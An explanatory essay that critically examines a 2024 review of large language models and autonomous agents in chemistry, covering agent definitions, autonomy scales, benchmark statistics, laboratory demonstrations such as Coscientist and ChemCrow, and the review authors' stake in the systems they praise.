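# The Ramos, Collison and White review of language models and autonomous agents in chemistry

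## What the review is and why it turns from language models to agents

*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (2024), by Mayk Caldas Ramos, Christopher Collison and Andrew White, is a survey article in the Royal Society of Chemistry journal *Chemical Science*. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large text collections to predict the next piece of text; ChatGPT runs on one. An agent is a program, usually with an LLM at its core, that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as searching a database or starting a laboratory robot, until it completes a task. The authors turn from LLMs to agents because they think an LLM on its own has learned too little reliable chemistry and has no way to look up the rest.

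### Authors, versions and method

The article lists three institutions: FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that builds AI systems for science; the Department of Chemical Engineering at the University of Rochester; and the School of Chemistry and Materials Science at Rochester Institute of Technology. White's contact address is at FutureHouse, Ramos's at the University of Rochester and Collison's at Rochester Institute of Technology. According to the University of Rochester, where White was an associate professor of chemical engineering, White had been testing early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI since September 2022.

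Ramos and colleagues write partly to win over chemists who have not yet taken up AI. They tell them that AI in chemistry is here to stay and predict that it will bring more jobs and greater progress. This aim explains the review's long introductory passages on how LLMs work, and probably some of its enthusiasm.

Ramos and colleagues submitted the manuscript on 15 June 2024, posted a preprint on arXiv soon afterwards and revised it there in July and November. Chemical Science accepted the article on 3 December and published it online on 9 December 2024. The article is in the journal's 2025 volume, at pages 2514–2572, so citations give either year.

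In the abstract of the first preprint, the authors left open whether specialist or generalist agents would speed chemistry more, and whether autonomous systems would do more than "co-pilots" that assist a chemist. The published abstract omits both questions and points instead to agents that handle several types of data and to closer collaboration between agents and experiments. Both questions remain open. In the published text the authors favour keeping a person in the workflow, but they do not test the alternatives against each other. They also toned down some claims, replacing a statement in an earlier preprint that LLMs had already "revolutionized" molecular design with one that LLMs are "opening new frontiers" in it.

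Ramos and colleagues do not say how they found or selected papers, and they give no search terms, list of databases, inclusion criteria or count of the works they screened. Theirs is therefore a narrative review, in which authors use their own judgement to choose what to discuss, rather than a systematic review, which follows a search protocol that another team could repeat. A narrative review can define terms, organise a scattered literature and show that something has been done at least once. It cannot establish how often agents succeed, because researchers seldom publish failures and the review's authors may omit those that are published. It also cannot rank systems that were scored on different tests. The selection deserves some attention because the authors discuss several systems they helped to build, though they declare no conflicts of interest.

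They expected the survey to age quickly and promised to maintain a public list of new studies on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the list's introduction, they say they don't aim to cover the whole literature and expect any published review to be outdated within months. Ecosyste.ms' *Large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (2024), an entry in an index of open-source projects, dates the list's creation to January 2024 and its latest change to 15 November 2024, with 28 issues open. The index took this snapshot about an hour after that change and more than three weeks before the article appeared, so it shows that the list was active shortly before publication but does not show whether they kept it up afterwards.

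### Molecules as text, and the four tasks

An LLM splits its input into tokens, fragments of text that it represents as numbers. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose "attention" mechanism compares each token with the others and weighs how much each one matters. Developers pretrain the network on unlabelled text, fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, and often adjust it further to match human preferences.

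The text can also be chemical notation. Chemists have long written molecules in SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), a notation from 1988 that represents a molecule's structure as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. The notation usually omits hydrogen. One molecule can have several valid strings, so ethanol can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`.

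Chemists also use systematic names, which follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Aspirin is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid in IUPAC nomenclature and `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` in SMILES. The two notations are harder to match for larger molecules. *BioMedGPT-Mol* (2025) gives both for the antimalarial drug quinacrine. The chlorine atom is easy to find in each, but the three fused rings are harder to match because the name represents them as "acridin", while in the SMILES string they take up more than half the characters and close through digits that are far apart.

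Ramos and colleagues organise the field around four tasks:

- **Property prediction:** a model estimates a compound's solubility, toxicity or other behaviour before anyone makes it.
- **Molecule generation:** a model starts from the desired properties and proposes structures that might have them, which chemists call inverse design.
- **Synthesis prediction:** a model looks for a route to the molecule from cheap, available and non-toxic starting materials. The first total synthesis of discodermolide, a natural product, took 36 steps and yielded 3.2%.
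- **Automation:** software and robots carry out the synthesis, purification and testing, and ideally feed the results back into the other three tasks.

The authors match each modelling task to a type of transformer. Encoder-only models, such as those based on Google's BERT, convert a whole string into a set of numbers, which suits property prediction. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, write one token at a time, which suits molecule generation. Encoder–decoder models turn one sequence into another, as in translation, which suits synthesis prediction, where the reactants are one sequence and the products the other. The authors acknowledge that this pairing is only a rule of thumb, because researchers have also begun to use decoder-only models for property prediction.

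### Why language models alone fall short

According to Ramos and colleagues, the largest chemical training corpus holds billions of tokens, almost two orders of magnitude fewer than the trillions Meta used to train its 2023 LLM, LLaMA2. Most of that corpus describes hypothetical molecules. Data on compounds that chemists have verifiably synthesised amount to tens of millions of tokens at most, less than 1/100,000 of LLaMA2's training data. Ramos and colleagues warn that a model trained on hypothetical structures may learn an inaccurate representation of real molecules.

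Ramos and colleagues emphasize the quality of data over its volume, because Reaxys, a comparatively small collection of reactions curated by people, was enough for state-of-the-art results in retrosynthesis, the planning of a synthesis backwards from its target. They suggest extracting better data from published papers. They hypothesize, but do not test, that the shortage of accessible, high-quality data is a major bottleneck on the way to a "super-human" digital chemist.

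Later work has made a strong version of that hypothesis harder to defend. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7, a general model without chemistry-specific fine-tuning, on nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, the patterns of peaks from which chemists work out a molecule's structure. Given the SMILES strings of 20 newly reported compounds, the model predicted the positions of hydrogen peaks more accurately than the specialist programs ChemDraw and MestReNova, and roughly tied with MestReNova on carbon. Twenty compounds from four structural families is a small sample, and Anthropic does not report how much chemistry the model's general training data contained. But a general model has reached the standard of specialist software on one routine task, even though Anthropic still describes chemical data as sparse, inconsistent in format and locked behind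 paywalls.

Poor data also distorts measurements of how well models perform. MoleculeNet, released in 2017, is the most widely used labelled dataset in the field, and researchers treat it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Ramos and colleagues, who draw heavily on the drug-discovery researcher Pat Walters, call it small, inconsistent and remote from many real problems. Its QM7, QM8 and QM9 datasets concern quantum properties that depend on a molecule's three-dimensional shape, yet modellers often predict them from SMILES strings, which capture that shape poorly. In its BACE dataset, many entries do not specify the spatial arrangement around certain atoms, so a model cannot tell which of several mirror-image or near-identical molecules was measured. Relevance is another problem, because a model may improve at predicting LogP, a measure of how a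 compound divides between an oily solvent and water, without helping anyone find a drug that the body absorbs better.

This criticism also applies to the review itself. Much of the authors' praise for encoder-only models, including MoLFormer, ChemBERTa-2 and SELFormer, rests on MoleculeNet scores, and they do not discount that praise accordingly. As a remedy, they recommend datasets of measurements on real compounds, such as the Therapeutics Data Commons. They also cite Rich and Birnbaum's more optimistic view that careful curation could turn existing messy public data into useful benchmarks.

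Other limits would remain even with perfect data. An LLM has no access to results published after its training ended. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, limits what a user can add by hand. The review's estimate of a few thousand usable tokens is now far out of date, but a limit still exists. LLMs also hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Ramos and colleagues see agents as the way to overcome these limits, because an agent can query a database, search the literature or run a calculation. They suggest at one point that agents may solve such problems "completely", but later concede that checking tools do not make an agent's answers hallucination-proof. The later position is sounder, because a tool helps only if the model calls it at the right moment and reports the result correctly.

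### Converting names to structures, in 2023 and now

The review's simplest example of an unaided LLM's weakness is a 2023 test in which Castro Nascimento and Pimentel gave ChatGPT five chemical tasks. It converted compound names to SMILES and back with about 27% accuracy, and had trouble telling alkanes from alkenes, benzene from cyclohexene, and *cis* from *trans* isomers. It did much better on some other tasks, with a perfect score on whether polymers dissolve in water, and did best on widely known topics. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) reports that, on a set of 630 molecules, GPT models similarly lacked a basic grasp of chemical names and failed even to count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string.

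Those results are now out of date, largely because of reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested several reasoning models without external tools. The models converted SMILES strings into IUPAC names with 29–44% accuracy, while most earlier models had scored close to zero.

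The marking method affects scores a good deal. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a parsing program could convert back to the right structure, because a molecule can have more than one valid name. *Chem-R* (2025) required an exact match, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that Runcie and colleagues had tested, scored 1% from SMILES to name and 33% from name to SMILES. The two tests also used different molecules, so marking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *SpecMol* (2025) also checked whether the name led back to the right structure, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 6% or less. These scores are not comparable enough to be read as a trend.

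The most recent figures come from *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models. Given a common name such as quinine, the models produced the correct IUPAC name in 44.5–78.8% of cases and the correct SMILES string in 29.4–56.6%. The ten include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but none of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the best current performance is probably higher. SMILES also held the models back on harder, multi-step questions, where differences in how well they handled it accounted for about 82% of the variance in total scores. A small specialist model, the four-billion-parameter one in *BioMatrix* (2026), does far better at converting IUPAC names to SMILES, with 92.8% exact matches, but gets only 55.2% in reverse.

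Hu and colleagues point out that search engines and professional software such as ChemDraw can answer these single-step questions almost perfectly. So the case for giving an LLM a tool for name conversion still holds, even though the 27% figure no longer describes current models.

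## How the review defines and classifies agents

Ramos and colleagues define an agent by a loop of observation and action that runs until the task is complete. An LLM that calls a name-conversion program, reads the result and continues its task already counts as one. They credit this definition to *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024), by Gao, Fang and colleagues, and warn that researchers have no agreed vocabulary for agents.

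### Agent modules and tools

Ramos and colleagues use trainability to separate the agent from its environment. The agent includes the components that make trainable decisions: the LLM, the code that runs it, its memory, its reasoning scheme and its policy (the rule that links observations to actions). The environment includes what they consider non-trainable: the task, datasets, external code, and the interfaces to other software and to automated laboratories. A robot arm is therefore part of the environment, even when the agent decides to move it.

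Four modules shape the agent's decisions: memory, planning, reasoning and profiling. Ramos and colleagues describe three kinds of memory. Sensory memory is knowledge in the model's parameters or in rules that programmers wrote into the agent's code. Short-term memory is what the agent has available during a task, mainly the text in its context window. Long-term memory is an external store, usually a database that represents each passage as a list of numbers so that the agent can find related passages. The review treats "sensory" as a synonym for procedural memory, or knowledge of how to do things, which is odd because psychologists use the word for the brief trace of what the senses have just taken in.

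Planning means working out a sequence of steps towards a goal, and reasoning means drawing conclusions from the available information. The two overlap in practice, as in chain-of-thought prompting, where an LLM writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Profiling gives the model a role, such as coder or domain expert, usually through a handwritten prompt. Developers can use it to build a team of agents from a single LLM.

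Tools are outside resources an agent can call, and its action space is the full set of actions available to it. Perception converts images, sound and other inputs into a form the LLM can process. Ramos and colleagues place perception in the environment because they do not regard it as a trainable decision, whereas Gao and colleagues treat it as one of the agent's modules.

To choose an action, the agent proposes candidates, evaluates them and selects one. An agent that needs a compound's solubility might propose searching a database or running a prediction model, rate the search higher because the database holds measured values, and select it. The agent then runs the search and receives the result as its next observation.

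### The ReAct pattern

Many of the agents in the review follow ReAct ("reason + act"), which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The LLM writes a thought about what it needs, takes an action such as a search, reads the resulting observation and writes another thought. In their notation, an agent normally chooses an action *a* from a set *A*, given a context *c* of all earlier observations and actions. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action in *L* that adds text to the context but does not change the environment, so it produces no observation.

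Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM-540B, a Google LLM, with a handful of handwritten examples and no further training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for chain-of-thought without a search tool. On the fact-checking test FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions without thoughts and 56.3% for chain-of-thought. In a hand-labelled sample from HotpotQA, hallucination accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, but reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of chain-of-thought's, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself when using ReAct. Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought worked best on both tests.

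The reason for ReAct's gains is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in a text-based game to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to alternating thought and action. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. ReAct is still a useful description of how an agent proceeds, but the pattern itself may not make an agent a good planner.

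### Coscientist as a worked example

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, which illustrates how the parts fit together. Its central module, the Planner, is a GPT-4 chat model with four commands. Ramos and colleagues call the four supporting modules tools, and the other labels below follow from their definitions.

| Part | What it does | Place in the scheme |
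|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses the next command | Agent |
| System prompt | Sets the Planner's role and lists its commands | Agent: profile |
| Conversation so far | Holds the request and earlier results | Agent: short-term memory |
| Web search | Writes queries, browses pages and returns answers | Environment: tool |
| Code execution | Runs Python in an isolated container | Environment: tool |
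| Documentation search | Finds and summarises hardware instructions | Environment: tool |
| Experiment command | Sends code to laboratory hardware | Environment: tool |

Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to carry out two standard reactions, one a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses a palladium catalyst to join two carbon fragments. Its Planner first searched the web for typical conditions and proportions. It then chose suitable reagents from the available stock solutions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot.

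The program used the wrong name for a command to the robot's heater–shaker, a device released after GPT-4's training data ended. The Planner then searched the documentation, received the relevant instructions as an observation, and corrected the program. The corrected version ran and yielded the intended product. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. The Planner's alternation of action and observation resembles ReAct, although Boiko and colleagues mention ReAct only as a possible improvement.

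### What the review changed in CoALA

Much of the scheme comes from CoALA, the framework that Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. They divide an agent's actions into external ones, such as controlling a robot or using a website, and internal ones, which operate on the agent's memory. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, reasoning, which updates working memory, and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

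Ramos and colleagues say they rename CoALA's "internal tools" as "agent modules" and its "external tools" as "tools" for clarity. But in CoALA, Sumers and colleagues write of internal and external *actions*, and use "tool" more narrowly, for services such as a calculator or translator that keep no record between calls. The review therefore describes components where CoALA describes operations, and it no longer treats learning as a separate category. This changes the description of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the code it writes as reusable skills. CoALA treats saving a skill as a learning action that changes the agent's procedural memory, whereas the review cites Voyager as an agent that develops new tools, which makes the skills part of the environment even though the agent wrote them.

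Sumers and colleagues also draw the agent's boundary differently, based on how much the agent controls a resource and how closely the parts depend on one another. Wikipedia is external because other people can edit it, but a private copy that only the agent can change counts as memory. They treat code that runs in an internal virtual environment as reasoning, so Coscientist's isolated Python container would arguably be part of the agent.

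The review's steps of proposal, evaluation and selection also match CoALA's. However, Sumers and colleagues classify ReAct as proposal only, because it generates one action without comparing it with alternatives, and they noted in 2023 that most agents worked this way. The review's three-step process is therefore better read as a full design that many agents implement only in part. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) kept CoALA's original arrangement, with the three steps in an internal loop and execution in an external one.

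### Problems with trainability, and Aviary's answer

The trainability rule doesn't cleanly separate an agent from its tools. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that developers write most profiles by hand. Boiko and colleagues used GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied it, so if "trainable" meant "trained by the agent's developers", Coscientist would contain no agent. If it means "possible to train", the handwritten prompt qualifies, but so do many tools. Coscientist's web searcher is an LLM, and its documentation search depends on a trained model that converts text into numbers. That search also stores passages in the way the review describes for long-term memory, so it could count as either part of the agent or a tool. Perception raises the same difficulty, since Gao and colleagues explain how developers can train a component to connect protein structures to an LLM.

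Three weeks after the review, a FutureHouse team that included White released a stricter version of the rule. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's work as a "language decision process", in which observations and actions are text. The environment has a state *s*. When the agent takes an action *a*, a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each new state *s*′, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) scores the action. The agent sees only an observation, which might not reveal the whole state. The agent is a policy π<sub>θ</sub> that maps observations to actions, where θ covers everything adjustable that can affect the choice, including the LLM's weights, its prompts and its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

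In Aviary, only interactions with the environment count as actions. Reasoning and memory retrieval, which are internal actions in CoALA, become part of the policy. Under this definition, a handwritten prompt belongs to the agent because someone could optimise it, even if no one has. This also suggests a better reading of the review's rule, in which the agent is whatever a given training set-up may adjust and the environment is whatever that set-up holds fixed. A trained model can then be a tool in one experiment and part of the agent in another. Narayanan and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt PaperQA2, a literature-search agent, as an environment in which other agents can work.

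In their own experiments they trained only the LLM. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at first solved 1% of a set of questions about DNA sequences, even with tools. They trained it on successful runs, initially from a larger model and then from its own attempts. It had to learn, for instance, that the questions number positions from one and the tools from zero. With training and a majority vote over 945 attempts, it reached 89%. It also matched the accuracy of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, at about a hundredth of the cost. The test had fewer than 200 questions, all multiple-choice, and the trained model did better on its training questions than on new ones. Because the tools stayed the same throughout, researchers can trace the improvement to the agent, which is a practical benefit of keeping the two separate.

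Later papers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* defines a basic agent as a model for a specific function, typically together with its tool. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) separates the agent from its tools and connects them through a standard software protocol. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* drops the trainability requirement and counts a system as an agent if it changes its next step in response to intermediate results, within limits that people set. Coscientist qualifies because it looked up the command it had got wrong, but a fixed pipeline does not, however long it is. This criterion is the most practical for classifying someone else's system because a reader needs only a record of the run to apply it.

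### Autonomy levels

Ramos and colleagues also sort agents by autonomy, using a scale that Gao and colleagues designed for biomedical research:

- **Level 0:** scientists use machine-learning models as tools and form the hypotheses themselves.
- **Level 1, research assistant:** scientists set the hypothesis and the tasks, and the agent carries them out with a limited range of tools.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** the agent helps refine the hypothesis and tests it with a wider range of tools.
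- **Level 3, scientist:** the agent develops hypotheses that go beyond existing research.

Gao and colleagues graded an agent separately on hypotheses, experiments and reasoning, and set its overall level by its weakest area. They put ChemCrow, an LLM agent with chemistry tools, at level 1 and said nobody had yet built an agent at level 2 or 3. Ramos and colleagues similarly place most of the agents they survey "mainly in level 1", but don't grade them one by one, so a reader cannot check the placement.

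The scale combines autonomy and reach. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external supervision or control. Reach is what the agent can affect through its tools. If Boiko and colleagues removed the experiment command, the Planner would choose its steps as freely as before but could no longer operate a robot. SciMON, a system in the review that generates research ideas from past papers, does work that Gao and colleagues associate with higher levels, but it controls no equipment. Reach also affects how much harm a bad instruction could do, and the review's scheme does not grade that harm.

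Some later frameworks separate these quantities better. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* grades cognitive and physical capability separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels that measure only how much people intervene. It notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) still mixes them, since one of its five autonomy levels is "tool-augmented".

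Level numbers from different papers are therefore not comparable. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* gives the robot systems Adam and Eve level 4 out of 5 because they adjust hypotheses based on results. Even people using the same scale can assign levels differently. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* applies Gao and colleagues' levels but assigns level 2 when a system varies its subtasks and tools from case to case. Coscientist seems to qualify because its strategy changed between runs, although people chose the reactions.

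The field has also advanced since the review. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but they describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Fang and two co-authors helped devise the four-level scale. "Mainly level 1" was a fair summary in 2024, but it should not be applied to the systems of 2026.

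### Five uses

The review's third way of sorting agents is by use. The first preprint had four categories, and Ramos and colleagues later added hypothesis creation:

- **Literature review:** PaperQA searches papers, gathers evidence and answers questions.
- **Chemical innovation:** ChemCrow and Coscientist plan and carry out chemical tasks.
- **Experiment planning:** BioPlanner drafts laboratory protocols, and CALMS helps scientists operate instruments.
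- **Cheminformatics:** CACTUS runs software that calculates or predicts molecular properties.
- **Hypothesis creation:** SciMON proposes research ideas, and ChemReasoner suggests catalysts and tests them by computer.

The categories overlap. Coscientist both plans and runs experiments, and ChemReasoner's catalysts would fit under chemical innovation. The categories help a chemist find a relevant system but give little information about its design or autonomy. The exception is hypothesis creation, which Ramos and colleagues connect to level 2 because an agent at that level must be able to help scientists refine hypotheses.

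## What graded comparisons, benchmarks and laboratory runs show about the agents

Ramos and colleagues support their case for agents with expert scores, benchmark results and experiments that yielded a real product. Expert scores show which answers chemists prefer, benchmarks estimate how often an agent is right, and an experiment shows that an agent can do something at least once. They present all three together and say little about how strong each kind of evidence is.

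### ChemCrow and its graders

ChemCrow is a GPT-4 agent that follows the ReAct pattern. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), Bran, Cox and colleagues gave it 18 tools for searching the literature, converting names to SMILES, looking up prices and patents, checking hazards, predicting reactions, planning syntheses and sending them to a robot. They gave the same 14 tasks, such as planning a drug's synthesis or explaining a reaction mechanism, to both ChemCrow and GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in the style of an ordinary assistant, as the paper's supplement describes.

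The chemists preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 overall, especially on harder tasks. They rated the two about equally for reasoning, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. They rated ChemCrow higher for accurate chemistry and for finishing tasks. GPT-4 did better on some easy tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could rely on memory.

Boiko and colleagues scored synthesis instructions for seven compounds from 1 to 5, counting anything below 3 as a failure. Tools seem to help most where the model's memory is weakest. GPT-4 with web search got full marks on four compounds and was the only system to reach 3 on ibuprofen, but some models without web search beat it on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, which are very common chemicals.

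Ramos and colleagues report that ChemCrow scored 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.79 for GPT-4. These numbers seem to come from an early version of the work, since the first preprint by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) reported 9.25 and 4.79. ChemCrow then had 13 tools, the test had 12 tasks, and the authors graded the answers themselves. They acknowledged that this could bias the scores and called for an impartial team of chemists to compare the answers. The later panel of four was a clear improvement, but the published article shows the panel's overall scores only in a chart. The panel's preference for ChemCrow is still better evidence than the figures in the review.

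Bran and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-4 grade the answers, acting as a teacher. This automatic grader scored ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally in the preprint, and scored plain GPT-4 higher in the published version. One task was making Takemoto's catalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions. ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis that the chemists rated highly, while GPT-4 proposed a long route that did not lead to the target. The automatic grader still gave GPT-4 the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues concluded that an LLM that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks what it needs to mark it, and tends to reward fluent writing. Ramos and colleagues report only the human scores.

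The team also ran one task five times. ChemCrow's tools found the correct products every time, but in two runs the model misread `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1` as an alkene, although its two-carbon side chain has no double bond, and so drew the wrong conclusion about the reaction. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake without tools in 2023.

The test compares GPT-4 with and without tools, and it does not include a chemist using the same tools by hand. Bran and colleagues concede that someone with access to the individual tools would probably have got the same result in the syntheses they ran on a robot. ChemCrow's contribution is to automate the steps between the tools.

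### PaperQA, BioPlanner and the size of a test

PaperQA, the literature-review agent, can search again if it judges its evidence insufficient. Its developers tested it on LitQA, a benchmark of 50 multiple-choice questions from biomedical papers published after September 2021, so that the LLMs would not have seen the papers in training. Ramos and colleagues report that PaperQA answered 69.5% correctly and people 66.8%, and conclude that it "exceeds human performance".

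PaperQA's lead of 2.7 percentage points over the human score amounts to 1.35 questions out of 50, and a different choice of questions could easily have produced a larger difference. The standard error of a score, which measures this kind of chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an accuracy *p* on *n* questions. For PaperQA's accuracy of 69.5% on 50 questions, it is about 6.5 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 82%, and the human score is well inside it. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions, so both are presumably averages over several runs or several people. Averaging evens out luck in individual attempts but not in the choice of questions. LitQA therefore doesn't show that PaperQA was better than the people tested, but it supports the claim that PaperQA was about as accurate, which was a notable result at the time.

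The review also reports a precision of 87.9% for PaperQA. If precision means the share of attempted questions that it got right, PaperQA attempted about 79% of the questions and declined the rest, which is useful in a literature tool. Ramos and colleagues add that it worked "without hallucination" on such data, but even 50 answers without hallucination would be compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 6%.

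*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) introduces LitQA2, a larger benchmark of 248 questions written by the developers of PaperQA2, PaperQA's successor. At a similar accuracy, the standard error falls to about 2.9 points, so even this test could not reliably detect a gap as small as the one on LitQA.

The clearest failure rate in the review is for BioPlanner. Its developers asked GPT-4 to turn written laboratory procedures into pseudocode, a structured list of steps that resembles a computer program. According to the review, 59 of 100 results were correct, and the most common error was a missing unit. The 95% interval is about 49% to 69%. The developers then used BioPlanner to write a protocol for growing and freezing *E. coli* bacteria, and it worked in the laboratory. That single success does not reveal that the system got about four in ten procedures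 wrong.

Boiko and colleagues tested how well Coscientist could optimise reactions, using two published datasets with a measured yield for every combination of reaction conditions. They gave the model up to 20 guesses to find a good combination and scored each guess by its normalised advantage, (*y* − *ȳ*)/(*y*<sub>max</sub> − *ȳ*), where *y* is the yield of the chosen conditions, *ȳ* the average yield and *y*<sub>max</sub> the best. Random guessing scores about 0 and the best conditions score 1. GPT-4's guesses improved as it received results, and it outscored standard Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, though they would have expected better first guesses if it had. This makes the improvement over successive guesses more persuasive than the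 final score.

Other scores in the review come from computer models rather than measurements. In ChemReasoner, a neural network that predicts reaction energies both guides the search for catalysts and scores the results. ChemReasoner outscored GPT-4, which had not been searching for high scores. ChatMOF designs metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, and within three rounds it raised the typical predicted surface area of its designs from 3,784 to 5,554 square metres per gram. Ramos and colleagues point out that nobody validated these structures or the molecules from another system, the Scientific Generative Agent. Such results show that an agent can find designs that a predictor rates highly, but laboratory tests are needed to show whether the materials can be made and would perform as predicted.

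### What a successful laboratory run shows

The table below compares four of the systems in the review that produced a physical result. The review is the source of the figures for LLM-RDF, a team of six agents that covers synthesis from literature search to purification, and for CRISPR-GPT, which helps plan gene-editing experiments.

| System | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Products of two coupling reactions | Supplied stock solutions and moved plates |
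| ChemCrow | An insect repellent and three known catalysts | Approved the launch of each synthesis |
| LLM-RDF | One gram of product at 86% yield and over 98% purity | Remained in the workflow to check the agents' proposals |
| CRISPR-GPT | About 70% editing efficiency for each of four genes in a human cell line | Gave constant feedback on the design |

These percentages measure the results of individual experiments, not how often the agent succeeds. A yield of 86% means that the reaction produced 86% of the maximum possible amount of product. An editing efficiency of 70% means that 70% of the targeted genetic material carried the edit. The 98.6% figure for Chemist-X, another agent in the review, is only the highest yield in a screen of many reaction conditions.

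A successful run shows that a long chain of steps can work. In Coscientist's couplings, an uncorrected error at any stage, from the search for conditions to the robot's code, could have ruined the experiment. Boiko and colleagues identified both products by comparing their mass spectra with those of reference compounds. These results refute any claim that language models cannot plan and direct a real reaction.

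The published results don't give a failure rate because nobody reports how many attempts, tasks or prompts the developers tried before choosing what to publish. A short run of successes is also weak evidence of reliability. ChemCrow's four robot syntheses all gave the expected compounds, but a system with a 47% success rate would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding all four times. The tasks also favoured ChemCrow because all four compounds were already known.

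In a harder test, which produced ChemCrow's one new compound, Bran and colleagues asked the agent to help find a chromophore (a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour) with peak absorption at 369 nanometres. ChemCrow trained a model on existing data and picked a candidate from 35 new molecules. The team made it and measured a peak at 336 nanometres. The model's typical error was 37 nanometres, so a miss of 33 is about what one would expect. The team describes the result as approximately the desired property, which is fair, but one molecule is not enough to tell whether ChemCrow chooses better than a chemist would.

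Laboratory automation can also produce a bad measurement that no one notices at the time. When Coscientist sent a caffeine sample to a remote robotic laboratory for analysis, its code ran successfully, but the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues found the fault in the results and called for automated quality control in such laboratories.

Claims to have made new materials are hard to check, as the dispute over A-Lab shows. Ramos and colleagues recount that the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported 41 new materials in 17 days, and that critics then questioned the experimental methods and whether the atoms had really formed new crystal structures. Boiko and colleagues could compare their products with known samples, but a new material has no reference sample, so its identity depends on how someone interprets the measurements. If the same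 automated system makes the materials and interprets the data, one error can affect the whole list. Ramos and colleagues use the episode to argue for rigorous standards and validation by human experts. The episode also weakens their use of A-Lab, in the same passage, as a sign of what LLMs can do for materials design.

### The authors' stake in the systems they praise

White co-wrote both ChemCrow and PaperQA, two of the most prominent agents in the review. ChemCrow's literature search runs on PaperQA's code, so the two are not independent successes. WikiCrow, which Ramos and colleagues praise for writing encyclopedia-style articles with fewer irrelevant statements than Wikipedia's, is also built on PaperQA. They describe two of White's earlier papers as "visionary". They end their discussion of future work with an imagined chemist who uses PaperQA2 and ChemCrow to solve a synthesis problem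 in one week, while a group using traditional methods commits to months of work. They present this as an illustration based largely on experience, and it is not a measured comparison.

This stake does not make the results false, and people who built a system may understand its weaknesses better than an outsider. Ramos and colleagues also praise agents they had no part in, such as Coscientist. But they describe a lead of one or two questions as superhuman performance, and they quote ChemCrow's scores without saying that they match a preprint whose authors did the grading. Each choice favours a system that White helped to build. Because of this stake, the review's adjectives and rankings need support from people outside the team, though the designs and raw results deserve the same weight as anyone else's.

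### Bloom's taxonomy as a measure of agents

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that agents can still hallucinate, and they say that weak benchmarks make agents hard to compare. They add that without agreed tests, nobody can say what would count as a "superhuman" digital chemist.

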